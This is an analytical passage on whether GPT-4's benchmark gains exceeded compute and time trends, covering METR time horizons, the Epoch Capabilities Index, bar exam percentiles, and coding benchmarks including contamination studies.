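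We can calculate GPT-4's own residual from METR's estimates, which the course page *AI Doubling Rate* reproduces with release dates. The next table uses a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons of the 12 record-setting models from GPT-2 to o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The fit gives a doubling time of 207 days, the same as METR's.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Trend line | Horizon ÷ trend |
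|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.4 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 1.4 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds | 8.3 seconds | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 74 seconds | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes | 17 minutes | 0.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 hours | 53 minutes | 1.8 |

GPT-4's horizon was 1.3 times the trend value, or about two and a half months ahead of the trend. The 12 models typically fall above or below the trend by a factor of about 1.5, so GPT-4's deviation is ordinary. Kwa and colleagues single out o3, not GPT-4, as significantly above the long-run trend.

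GPT-4's horizon was nine times as long as GPT-3.5's after only a year, when the trend would have given a factor of 3.4. This comparison makes GPT-4 look much more impressive, partly because GPT-3.5 was at half the trend value. GPT-4 made up that shortfall, much as it had for training compute.

An argument that GPT-4 broke this trend should be based only on earlier models. On a line through GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the time horizon doubles every 289 days and reaches 1.5 minutes by March 2023. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 times that. GPT-4 looks ordinary against METR's line partly because nine of the line's 12 points are GPT-4 and later models.

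Three points are very few for a trend, though, and two of these are uncertain. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested later models that OpenAI advertised as equivalent. The step to GPT-4 also coincides with a change from one set of tasks to another. Models with horizons under a minute get almost all their successes on a separate set of one-step tasks that take people up to 30 seconds, while the longer tasks come from other collections. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates between the two sets. GPT-3 failed all the longer tasks.

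METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports new estimates from a revised set of 228 tasks. GPT-4's horizon fell to 3.5 minutes, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.9, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR did not run GPT-3 again, so the following comparison combines GPT-3's old value with the new estimates.

| Step | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Doubling every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36 times | about 24 times | 30 times |
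| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25 times | 61 times | 19 times |

On the original tasks, the step to GPT-4 was larger than the step to GPT-5. On the revised tasks, the step to GPT-4 is slightly below the trend, while the step to GPT-5 is three times what the trend predicts. Whether Epoch's two multiples look similar therefore depends on which version of the tasks it uses.

Kwa and colleagues expected the slope of the trend to be more reliable than any single horizon, because an easy set of tasks raises every model's estimate together. But the revision moved GPT-4 and GPT-5 in opposite directions, which shows the limits of that argument. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two either way. METR had also just corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, and the correction lowered recent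 horizons by up to 20% but affected older ones less. GPT-4's residual of 1.3 is well within these margins, and with the revised horizon of 3.5 minutes, GPT-4 would be slightly below the original line.

This trend also differs from a compute trend because it tracks horizons over calendar time. It therefore reflects everything developers did to improve their models, including bigger training runs, better algorithms and more training for agentic work.

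### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's overall measure, covers more than software and combines a model's scores on at least four tests into one number. For each test, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score at each level of ability. It estimates the curves and the models' abilities together, and infers how hard each test is from the scores of models that took several tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but a 10-point gain is meant to represent the same improvement anywhere on it.

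GPT-4 has an ECI of 126.2 in Epoch AI's data on leading models, with a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1.

| Model | Release | ECI | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (65 billion parameters) | February 2023 | 109.7 | 16.5 |
| PaLM 2 (largest version) | May 2023 | 114.7 | 11.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June version | June 2023 | 113.0 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4, June version | June 2023 | 121.9 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | −0.3 |

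GPT-4 scored 16.5 points above the best earlier model in the table, while the leading non-reasoning models after it gained only about 6 points a year. But the table has only four earlier models, all sizes of Meta's LLaMA, which appeared 18 days before GPT-4. The index excludes models from before 2023, as a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out, so GPT-3 and PaLM have no score and there is no earlier trend to compare GPT-4 with.

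LLaMA at least allows a check on compute. According to Ruan and colleagues' figures, its four sizes used between 4.0 × 10²² and 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Their ECI rises by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Extending that line to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP predicts an ECI of 129.5 for GPT-4, three points above its actual score. The prediction ranges from 128 to 132 across the compute values that the leaked hardware figures allow.

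This is a long extrapolation, to 38 times the compute of the largest LLaMA, and it probably predicts too high a score for any large model. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is about four points below the same line, even though Meta had the benefit of more than a year of better methods. GPT-4's shortfall of three points therefore doesn't indicate that OpenAI used its compute poorly. Because GPT-4 scored below the line, the shortfall also suggests that the difference in compute is enough to explain its large lead over LLaMA.

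Individual values are also noisy. The June update of GPT-4 scores four points below the original, and it's hard to believe that OpenAI made its flagship that much worse in three months. The values also shift as Epoch adds data, because it fits all the models together. In a later version of the index, shown on Epoch's page for GPT-4, GPT-4 has 122 and LLaMA 102. Both values fell, and the gap grew to 20 points.

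The index offers a rough check on METR's conflicting estimates. When Epoch launched it, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 23.8 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would mean the time horizon grew by a factor of 27, close to the 25 from METR's original tasks and far from the 61 from the revised ones. METR's results were not an input to the index at launch, but Epoch's conversion rate dates from before the revision, so this comparison can't show which set of tasks is better.

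According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index far longer than any later model. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it, the lead has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks. GPT-4 kept its lead for so long partly because OpenAI's competitors were far behind in compute.

Growth in the index sped up a year and a half after GPT-4. Epoch AI reports that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models comes from a series that begins with GPT-4, so it can't show whether GPT-4 was a jump from earlier models.

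If the March 2022 version of GPT-3.5 was as capable as the June 2023 version, the record rose by about 13 points in the year up to GPT-4's release, nearly as fast as it has risen since reasoning models arrived. The rise was probably larger, because OpenAI kept improving GPT-3.5 between those versions. In the year after GPT-4's release, the record rose by 0.3 points.

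## The exam results

The most widely repeated claims about GPT-4 came from exams written for people. OpenAI's technical report listed 34 results, including the bar exam and three sommelier tests, alongside GPT-3.5's results on the same exams. Four of the 34 results were from programming tests. On the other 30, GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on 22, the same on seven and lower on one.

### How OpenAI ran the exams

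OpenAI tested GPT-4 on recent official exam papers or on practice papers from purchased study guides. For multiple-choice sections, it gave the model worked answers to similar questions, had it write an explanation, and then took its answer. OpenAI usually refined this procedure on one paper, then ran a second paper once for the published score. It also ran free-response questions only once. Hired graders marked the formal essays, and OpenAI marked other written answers against official guidelines. The exception was the bar exam, which collaborators at Casetext, a legal software company, and CodeX, a Stanford research centre, ran.

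GPT-3.5 could not read images, so when a multiple-choice question included a diagram, it got only a placeholder. It is therefore fairer to compare it with GPT-4 running without images, which OpenAI also reported. The next table lists some of the largest gains and the exams where scores barely changed. Where OpenAI gives a range of percentiles, the table uses the low end.

| Exam (scale) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 without images | GPT-4 | Percentile, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
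|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (0–400) | 213 | 298 | 298 | 10th to 90th |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal (0–150) | 43 | 87 | 87 | 31st to 99th |
| GRE Quantitative (130–170) | 147 | 157 | 163 | 25th to 80th |
| AP Macroeconomics (1–5) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 33rd to 84th |
| LSAT (120–180) | 149 | 161 | 163 | 40th to 88th |
| GRE Verbal (130–170) | 154 | 165 | 169 | 63rd to 99th |
| GRE Writing (0–6) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 54th, unchanged |
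| AP English Language (1–5) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14th, unchanged |
| AP English Literature (1–5) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8th, unchanged |
| AMC 10 (0–150) | 36 | 36 | 30 | 10th to 6th |

The GRE and LSAT are American admission tests for graduate school and law school. AP exams let high school students earn university credit, and the AMC 10 is a mathematics contest for students in tenth grade or below.

GPT-4 got one fewer question right than GPT-3.5 on the AMC 10, scoring five out of 25 rather than six, with each question worth six points. Random guessing would also get five right on average, since each question has five options. On the AMC 12, the version for older pupils, GPT-4 got ten right and GPT-3.5 got five. These results are too noisy to reveal much about a trend, but they show that GPT-4 was still poor at contest mathematics.

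The English results are harder to interpret. An AP grade covers a wide range of marks, and OpenAI did not publish GPT-3.5's marks, so GPT-4 may have improved without reaching the next grade. In AP English Literature, GPT-4 earned 73% of the multiple-choice marks but only 39% of the marks for its three essays, and GRE Writing consists entirely of two essays. GPT-4 also showed no gain on the art history, environmental science and psychology exams, where GPT-3.5 already had the top grade.

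### A trend with one earlier point

Predicting an exam score from compute requires several earlier models that took the same exam and whose compute is known. PaLM, Chinchilla and the smaller models that analysts used for MMLU had not taken these exams. The only earlier model in OpenAI's table is GPT-3.5. One model is not enough to determine a trend, and the estimate of GPT-3.5's compute is uncertain.

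The next table compares the exam gains with GPT-4's gain on MMLU, which is itself made of exam questions and where GPT-4 scored about as its compute predicted. The gains are in log-odds and use the scores of GPT-4 without images. The table includes the exams for which both models' share of the marks is available. The GRE shares come from reversing OpenAI's scoring formula, which is 130 plus 40 times the share of right answers. The bar exam figures come from tests described below.

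| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | 60% | 87.5% | 1.54 |
| Certified Sommelier, theory | 58% | 86% | 1.49 |
| Advanced Sommelier, theory | 46% | 77% | 1.37 |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 29% | 58% | 1.23 |
| Bar exam, multiple choice | 49.2% | 75.7% | 1.17 |
| Introductory Sommelier, theory | 80% | 92% | 1.06 |
| GRE Quantitative | 42.5% | 67.5% | 1.03 |
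| **MMLU, for comparison** | 70.0% | 86.4% | 1.00 |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment | 53% | 75% | 0.98 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 40% | 63% | 0.95 |
| AMC 12 | 20% | 32% | 0.63 |
| AMC 10 | 24% | 24% | 0.00 |

The median gain on the 11 exams is 1.06, almost the same as on MMLU. Some exams show larger gains, but a GRE section has only 40 questions, so the standard error of its gain is about 0.5. Judged by right and wrong answers, GPT-4's exam results were about as surprising as its MMLU score.

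### The bar exam forecast

The bar exam is the only exam here with a longer record. In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz reported that GPT-3.5 scored 50.3% on the multiple-choice part. This was its best result in 107 trial runs with different prompts and settings, and it came from asking the model to rank its top three choices. The average student gets 68%, and about 60% is usually enough to be on course for a pass. Bommarito and Katz wrote that a model might pass within 0 to 18 months.

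GPT-4 did so less than three months later. The day after the release, the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy remarked that the low end of the forecast had proved accurate. But Bommarito and Katz had based the timing on "anecdotal evidence" about GPT-4 and an open model called Bloom, not on an extrapolation from compute or earlier scores. OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 when they wrote. They also forecast only a pass, not its margin.

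Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) later published the scores needed for an extrapolation in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*. They gave the same multiple-choice exam to a series of OpenAI models. The three smallest scored between 8.5% and 23.9%, no better than guessing. A version of GPT-3 scored 34.2%, the GPT-3.5 model from the December tests scored 45.1%, ChatGPT scored 49.2% and GPT-4 scored 75.7%. The GPT-3.5 score is lower than the earlier 50.3% partly because it averages over prompts instead of taking the best one.

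With Epoch AI's compute estimates, a log-odds line from GPT-3 through the December model predicts 56% for GPT-4, and a line through ChatGPT predicts 64%. Correcting for guessing raises these predictions to 62% and 71%. GPT-4 scored 5 to 19 points above the four predictions.

The apparent break from the trend depends on a line through just two models, and the compute of one is a guess. If GPT-3.5 used half as much compute as Epoch estimates, the uncorrected line through ChatGPT predicts 77%, slightly more than GPT-4 scored. The predictions are also low because the gain before GPT-4 was small. Log-odds on the bar questions rose by 0.62 from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, while log-odds on MMLU rose by 1.09 from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. GPT-4's gains in log-odds on the two tests were similar.

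### How percentiles enlarge a jump

Most readers saw the bar exam result as a move from the 10th percentile to the 90th. A percentile is the share of candidates who scored lower. Because scores cluster around the average, a few extra points raise a candidate's percentile a lot near the average and very little near the top or bottom.

In OpenAI's GRE results, similar score gains produced different percentile gains. GPT-4 with images scored 16 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the quantitative section, a rise of 55 percentile points. It scored 15 points higher on the verbal section, but that was a rise of only 36 percentile points because GPT-3.5's verbal score was already above average.

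For the bar exam, the calculation is

percentile = Φ((score − mean) / standard deviation)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. For people taking the exam for the first time, the mean is about 288 and the standard deviation about 35. GPT-3.5's 213 is 2.1 standard deviations below the mean, at the 2nd percentile. GPT-4's 298 is 0.3 above it, at the 62nd. Ten extra points would have taken GPT-3.5 past fewer than 2% of these candidates, but ten points around the mean take a candidate past 11%.

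An 85-point gain starting from GPT-4's score would add at most 38 percentile points, compared with the 60 that GPT-4 gained. Still, 85 points is 2.4 standard deviations, so the jump was large on any scale. Percentiles made it look larger than the gains on other exams. For example, the bar gain of 80 percentile points is well above the biology olympiad's 68, but the two gains are nearly equal in log-odds, at least on the bar's multiple-choice half.

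### Whom GPT-4 beat

The mean of 288 and the 62nd percentile come from *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), in which Martínez tried to find the source of the 90th percentile figure. The exam's national administrators do not publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source. A footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues referred to a generally available chart. Martínez found that a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on a February 2019 chart from Illinois.

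Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score lower. In Illinois, 426 of the 710 people who took the February 2021 exam were repeating it. Martínez recalculated GPT-4's rank against three other groups.

| Comparison group | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, multiple choice | GPT-4, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 2nd | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
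| July candidates | 1st | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 0 | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile among candidates who passed, instead of the 45th. The 48th seems to be the percentile for a score of 300, and the 45th agrees with the paper's method.

The July figure is the most direct because it comes from a published Illinois chart, though nationally about 23% of July candidates are also repeating the exam. For first-time candidates, Martínez had to assume that scores follow a bell curve and infer its width from New York pass rates. The 15th percentile for essays is the least certain figure because Martínez removed everyone with an essay score below 135. People can pass with a lower essay score if their multiple-choice score is strong enough, and counting them would raise GPT-4's rank.

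The right comparison group depends on the question. Candidates who passed are the natural group for judging whether GPT-4 could match lawyers, although Martínez points out that they had little reason to aim far above the pass mark. The choice matters less for the size of the jump from GPT-3.5. On a bell curve, a rise from the 10th percentile to the 90th is 2.6 standard deviations. Both models rank lower among first-time candidates, but the rise is still 2.4 standard deviations. Martínez also calls the improvement impressive.

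Katz and Bommarito rejected the correction in Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called the 90th percentile conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither reason addresses the objection about February. Martínez's July chart, from 2018, also predates the pandemic but puts GPT-4 at the 68th percentile.

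### The jump in points

Katz and colleagues break the scores down by component. Their total for GPT-4 is 297, one point below OpenAI's.

| Component | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (of 200) | 116 | 157 | 41 |
| Essays (of 120) | 60 | 84 | 24 |
| Performance test (of 80) | 37 | 56 | 19 |
| Total (of 400) | 213 | 297 | 84 |

The multiple-choice gain is well supported. *Caveat Lector* (2024) objected that nobody had replicated the exam and doubted that OpenAI had checked its training data for the questions, but OpenAI reported checking and finding no matches. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half and got 75.6%, against the original 75.7%. The score was 70.9% when the prompt simply asked for an answer and 79.5% when it included worked examples.

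The other 43 points depend on how Katz and colleagues graded the written answers. Two of them, a law professor and a practising lawyer, agreed on scores by comparing GPT-4's answers with good answers that state bars had published. They had no official marking guide or training as bar examiners, and they knew which answers came from GPT-4. Other lawyers, who graded samples without knowing which came from GPT-4, gave equal or higher grades. Katz and colleagues then converted grades to points proportionally, so 4.2 out of 6 became 84 out of 120. Bar examiners instead rescale written marks to match the spread of multiple-choice scores, so an official score for GPT-4 could have been higher or lower.

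Martínez finds GPT-4's gain on the written part of the bar exam suspicious because GPT-4 did not improve on the AP English papers or GRE Writing. However, those exams reward good prose, while bar essays mainly reward stating the law correctly. On one evidence question, ChatGPT missed one of the four requirements for expert testimony and discussed a rule that the question did not ask about, while GPT-4 covered all four requirements and stayed on topic.

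GPT-4 would have failed with ChatGPT's written marks, because its total would have been 254, below the pass mark in every state that uses the exam. Its average written grade was 4.2, but about 3.4 would have been enough to reach 270, the most common pass mark. Apart from the writing, its 41-point gain over ChatGPT on multiple choice is about 2.3 standard deviations among first-time candidates, enough to move from the 6th percentile to the 79th on that half of the exam.

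## The coding results

GPT-4's scores on MMLU and most exams were about what you would expect from its compute. Coding scores are harder to judge from compute because two models with the same compute can get very different scores if one trained on much more code. The only public test for which OpenAI published a prediction made before GPT-4 was finished is also a coding test.

### HumanEval scores and compute

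In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public Python code. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the code-sharing site Codex's training data came from, already held solutions to many existing problems. Each problem describes what a function should do and comes with an average of 7.7 hidden tests.

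| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Code in training | HumanEval, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 12-billion version | 2.2 × 10²² | no special code training | 0% |
| Codex, 12 billion | 2.9 × 10²² | 100 billion extra tokens of Python | 28.8% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | about 5% | 15.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | about 5% | 26.2% |
| PaLM-Coder, 540 billion | slightly more than PaLM | the same, then extra Python | 36% |
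| GPT-3.5 | about 2.6 × 10²⁴ | undisclosed | 48.1% |
| GPT-4 | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ | undisclosed | 67.0% |

The 0% in the chart in Chen and colleagues' paper is the score of a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, though people often quote it as the score of the 175-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues add that all the GPT models they tested scored near zero. The score for the smaller PaLM comes from *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023).

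No single line relates these scores to compute. Codex took only a third more compute than the GPT-3 model it started from, but scored 28.8% where that model scored 0%. It also scored slightly higher than the largest PaLM, which used almost 90 times as much compute. Even a Codex model a thousandth of the size, with 12 million parameters, solved 2% of the problems. Chen and colleagues found that starting from GPT-3 made Codex learn faster but, surprisingly, did not make it better in the end.

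Google's models show the same effect. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM took nearly nine times the compute of the 62-billion-parameter version and scored 10 points higher. Extra training on Python, which produced PaLM-Coder, added another 10 points. That training would have increased PaLM's compute by only 13% even if Google had used as many extra tokens as OpenAI did for Codex. *Code Llama* (2023) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Meta model specialised in Python outscored the general 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

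Model size still matters for coding scores. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) point out in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that PaLM roughly matched Codex after training on a fiftieth as much Python. They think larger models learn more about Python from other programming languages and ordinary text. But compute predicts coding scores well only among models with a similar mix of training data, and OpenAI has not disclosed the mix for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

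### What each baseline predicts

The next table extends several trends in log-odds to GPT-4's estimated compute. The LLaMA trend uses Meta's four models, for which *StarCoder* (2023) reports scores from 10.5% to 23.7%. A single model doesn't determine a slope, so the GPT-3.5 rows use the slopes of the other two families.

| Baseline | Predicted for GPT-4 | GPT-4 minus prediction |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 62 to 540 billion | 40% | +27 |
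| LLaMA, 7 to 65 billion | 55% | +12 |
| GPT-3.5, rising at PaLM's rate | 63% | +4 |
| GPT-3.5, rising at LLaMA's rate | 66% | +1 |

GPT-4 is far above the PaLM trend and almost on the trends that start from GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 scored 22 points higher than PaLM with about the same estimated compute, which accounts for more than half of GPT-4's 41-point lead over PaLM. If GPT-3.5 used only as much compute as GPT-3, the trends in the last two rows would predict 76% and 81%, and GPT-4 would be below both.

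HumanEval scores also depend on who runs the test, as Ruan and colleagues' much higher results showed. OpenAI's 67.0% for GPT-4 is for the base model, before post-training. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* lists a second pair of results, 82% for GPT-4 and 68.9% for GPT-3.5. The gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 varies less than the scores. In log-odds, it is 0.78 in OpenAI's results, 0.72 in the survey's second pair and 0.99 in Ruan and colleagues' tests. None is larger than the gain of 1.00 on MMLU.

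### OpenAI's prediction

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on part of HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It recorded the predictions before training ended, using only information available before training began. The formula is

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and the average is over a set of problems. C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants fitted to the smaller models.

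The logarithm makes small improvements visible that an ordinary score would hide. In an invented example, the left side is 4 for a model with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute and 2 for one with a thousandth, which correspond to typical pass rates of 1.8% and 13.5%. Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the left side, so the formula predicts 0.71 for the target, a pass rate of 49%. With only one attempt at each problem, this smooth improvement would look like a sudden jump from almost nothing.

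The method requires every model in the fit to solve every problem at least once, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore took many samples and left out the 15 hardest problems. It divided the other 149 into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them and fitted each group separately. It published a chart only for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reports that four of the other five predictions were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

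OpenAI does not explain that miss. One possible cause is that the formula assumes failures disappear entirely with enough compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) fitted a similar formula to mathematics problems but added a constant for failures that remain however much compute is used. The constant was well above zero with one attempt per problem and vanished only at around 100 attempts. Such failures would matter most on easy problems, where a large model makes few other mistakes.

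The prediction is impressive, but it isn't a prediction of the 67% score. Averaging logarithms gives each problem's rare successes much more weight than an ordinary average does. OpenAI published no forecast for the whole test and no error figures for the five groups without a chart.

### Why outsiders could not repeat it

Anyone repeating the calculation would need the smaller models or their pass rates, their training compute, and the list of problems in each group. OpenAI published none of these in usable form. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the method as undisclosed.

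Outside researchers could test the idea only on their own models. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two series of small models and sampled answers to each problem until one passed, up to 100,000 times. From models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted that a 2.4-billion-parameter model would pass 5.987% of attempts on HumanEval, and it passed 5.990%. The error in their second series was larger, at about 3%, and a simpler version of the method had errors of 9% and 21%. They also extrapolated much less far than OpenAI, since their target model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the next-largest model, compared with at least a thousand times for GPT-4.

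Schaeffer and colleagues tested longer extrapolations on Pythia, a family of open models. Their forecasts from compute became reliable only when the largest model in the fit was trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. OpenAI forecast accurately across a factor of a thousand in compute, which is better than outsiders have achieved, perhaps because OpenAI left out the hardest problems and grouped the rest by difficulty. The Pythia target was trained with only about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so the Pythia result may not apply to larger models.

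OpenAI's successful prediction is also consistent with GPT-4 scoring 27 points above the PaLM trend. As with the loss forecast, the small models shared GPT-4's training methods, so the prediction already included any advantage over Google from more or better code. The prediction is good evidence that GPT-4's coding ability did not jump suddenly during the last thousandfold increase in compute, at least on these problems.

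### LeetCode and Codeforces

OpenAI's report also includes harder programming tests. LeetCode is a site where programmers practise for job interviews, and Codeforces runs programming contests.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, easy | 12 of 41 (29%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| LeetCode, medium | 8 of 80 (10%) | 21 of 80 (26%) |
| LeetCode, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 (7%) |
| Codeforces rating | 260 | 392 |

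GPT-4 solved 33% of the LeetCode problems overall and GPT-3.5 solved 12%, a gain of 1.3 in log-odds, which is larger than the gain on HumanEval. On the easy problems alone, the gain was 2.0, with a standard error of about 0.5. OpenAI found no LeetCode questions in its training data, but it did not give the questions' dates, so some of the gain could come from problems that GPT-4 had seen in another form.

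The Codeforces ratings put both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the bottom 5% of contestants. OpenAI ran each model on ten recent contests of about six problems, with ten attempts per problem. It then simulated entering the same contest repeatedly until the rating settled, and averaged the results. In about half of the simulations the model solved nothing, which gave it a rating of zero. GPT-4's best result in a single contest was about 1,300, compared with 1,000 for GPT-3.5. Because the averages include so many zeros, the 132-point difference between them is a poor measure of how much GPT-4 had improved, but the ratings do show that it was still a very weak contest programmer. By 2025, *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) was examining claims that language models outperform elite human contestants.

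### Old problems against new ones

Soon after GPT-4's release, the programmer Horace He tried it on some of the easiest Codeforces problems. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Most of GPT-4's training data dates from before September 2021, and it probably solved the old problems because that data included solutions to them.

In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed down the date of the change. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, it also produced a link to the contest the problem came from, which it could only have memorised. They note that this doesn't affect OpenAI's Codeforces rating, because OpenAI used recent contests.

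He's sample was small, but if a problem's age made no difference, all ten successes would fall among the old problems only about once in 185,000 tries. The sample is much less informative about how good GPT-4 was at new problems, since ten failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. He's test also can't show whether GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5, because it did not include GPT-3.5.

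A much larger study, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023), did include both models. It used 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. On older problems, both models passed more test cases when a problem appeared more often on GitHub, even after allowing for difficulty. On newer problems, GPT-4's results had no relationship with GitHub mentions. This is strong evidence of contamination, because if popular problems were just easier for the models, the relationship should have continued after the cutoff.

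But GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3.5 at every difficulty level in both periods. Contamination raised GPT-4's scores on old problems but did not account for all of its lead. Neither model solved any of the 70 or so newer problems from Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles. However, Roberts and colleagues asked for the final number on those problems, not for code to calculate it.

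GPT-4's results on LeetCode were better than those He found. *Comparing large language models and human programmers for generating programming code* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved every task from before September 2021 within five attempts. On later tasks, it solved 86% of the easy ones, 58% of the medium ones and 15% of the hard ones. Memory clearly helped, but GPT-4 could also write correct programs for simple problems it had not seen.

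### How much of the gain holds on unseen problems

HumanEval itself was at risk of contamination. OpenAI published the problems in July 2021, two months before GPT-4's main data cutoff, and later found matches for 25% of them in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 scored 65.6% on the remaining problems, which implies about 71% on the matched ones. Even if GPT-3.5 gained nothing from contamination, using the 65.6% score for GPT-4 would reduce its lead only from 18.9 points to 17.5.

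That correction may be too small, because OpenAI's check looked for exact matches of 50 characters and would miss reworded problems. A better test of GPT-4 uses problems published after its release. In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 such contest problems, published between May 2023 and May 2024. GPT-4 and its update GPT-4 Turbo beat every other model except Claude 3 Opus by a large margin, both at writing code and at related tasks such as repairing it, although some smaller models had matched or beaten GPT-4 on HumanEval. Many open models tuned for coding did well on HumanEval but poorly on the new problems, which Jain and colleagues suspect reflects overfitting. Closed models such as GPT-4 generally did well on both.

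Testing a model on problems with known dates can reveal large drops in its success rate after its training cutoff. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports that the success rate of GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, fell from 52.0% to 32.8% in Java on problems from after the cutoff. The rate stayed low but steady in OCaml and Haskell, which have much less public code to learn from.

Most of GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 on short, simple functions therefore probably holds on unseen problems. GPT-4 also improved on new contest problems, but from a very low level, and no published comparison reliably measures that gain. Its near-perfect results on old contest problems are poor evidence of programming ability.

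## Causes of the gains other than compute

The predictions so far are based mainly on training compute, but GPT-4 also differed from earlier models in its newer methods and its data, and OpenAI chose how to pose the benchmark questions. Any of these factors could have raised GPT-4's score above what its compute predicts, but only if it helped GPT-4 more than it helped the models used to make the prediction.

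The causes are easier to compare when each is converted into MMLU points. At GPT-4's level, doubling training compute adds 3 to 4 points, according to both McAleese's line and the log-odds trend from GPT-3 through PaLM.

### Better algorithms and data

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how fast developers learned to get the same performance from less compute. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula to the models' losses on standard texts. In their version, each year of progress works like a fixed percentage increase in model size and training data:

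effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

The constants a and b come from the fit. By this measure, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7x gain in compute efficiency per year.

OpenAI released GPT-4 about 33 months after it published GPT-3, enough time for the compute needed to reach a given performance to halve four times. If both models used average methods for their dates, GPT-4 got 16 times as much out of each operation as GPT-3. It also used 67 times the raw compute, so its "effective" compute was about 1,100 times GPT-3's. PaLM was only 11 months older than GPT-4, so the same assumption gives a gain of 2.5 times from better methods. GPT-4 used 8 times PaLM's raw compute and 21 times its effective compute.

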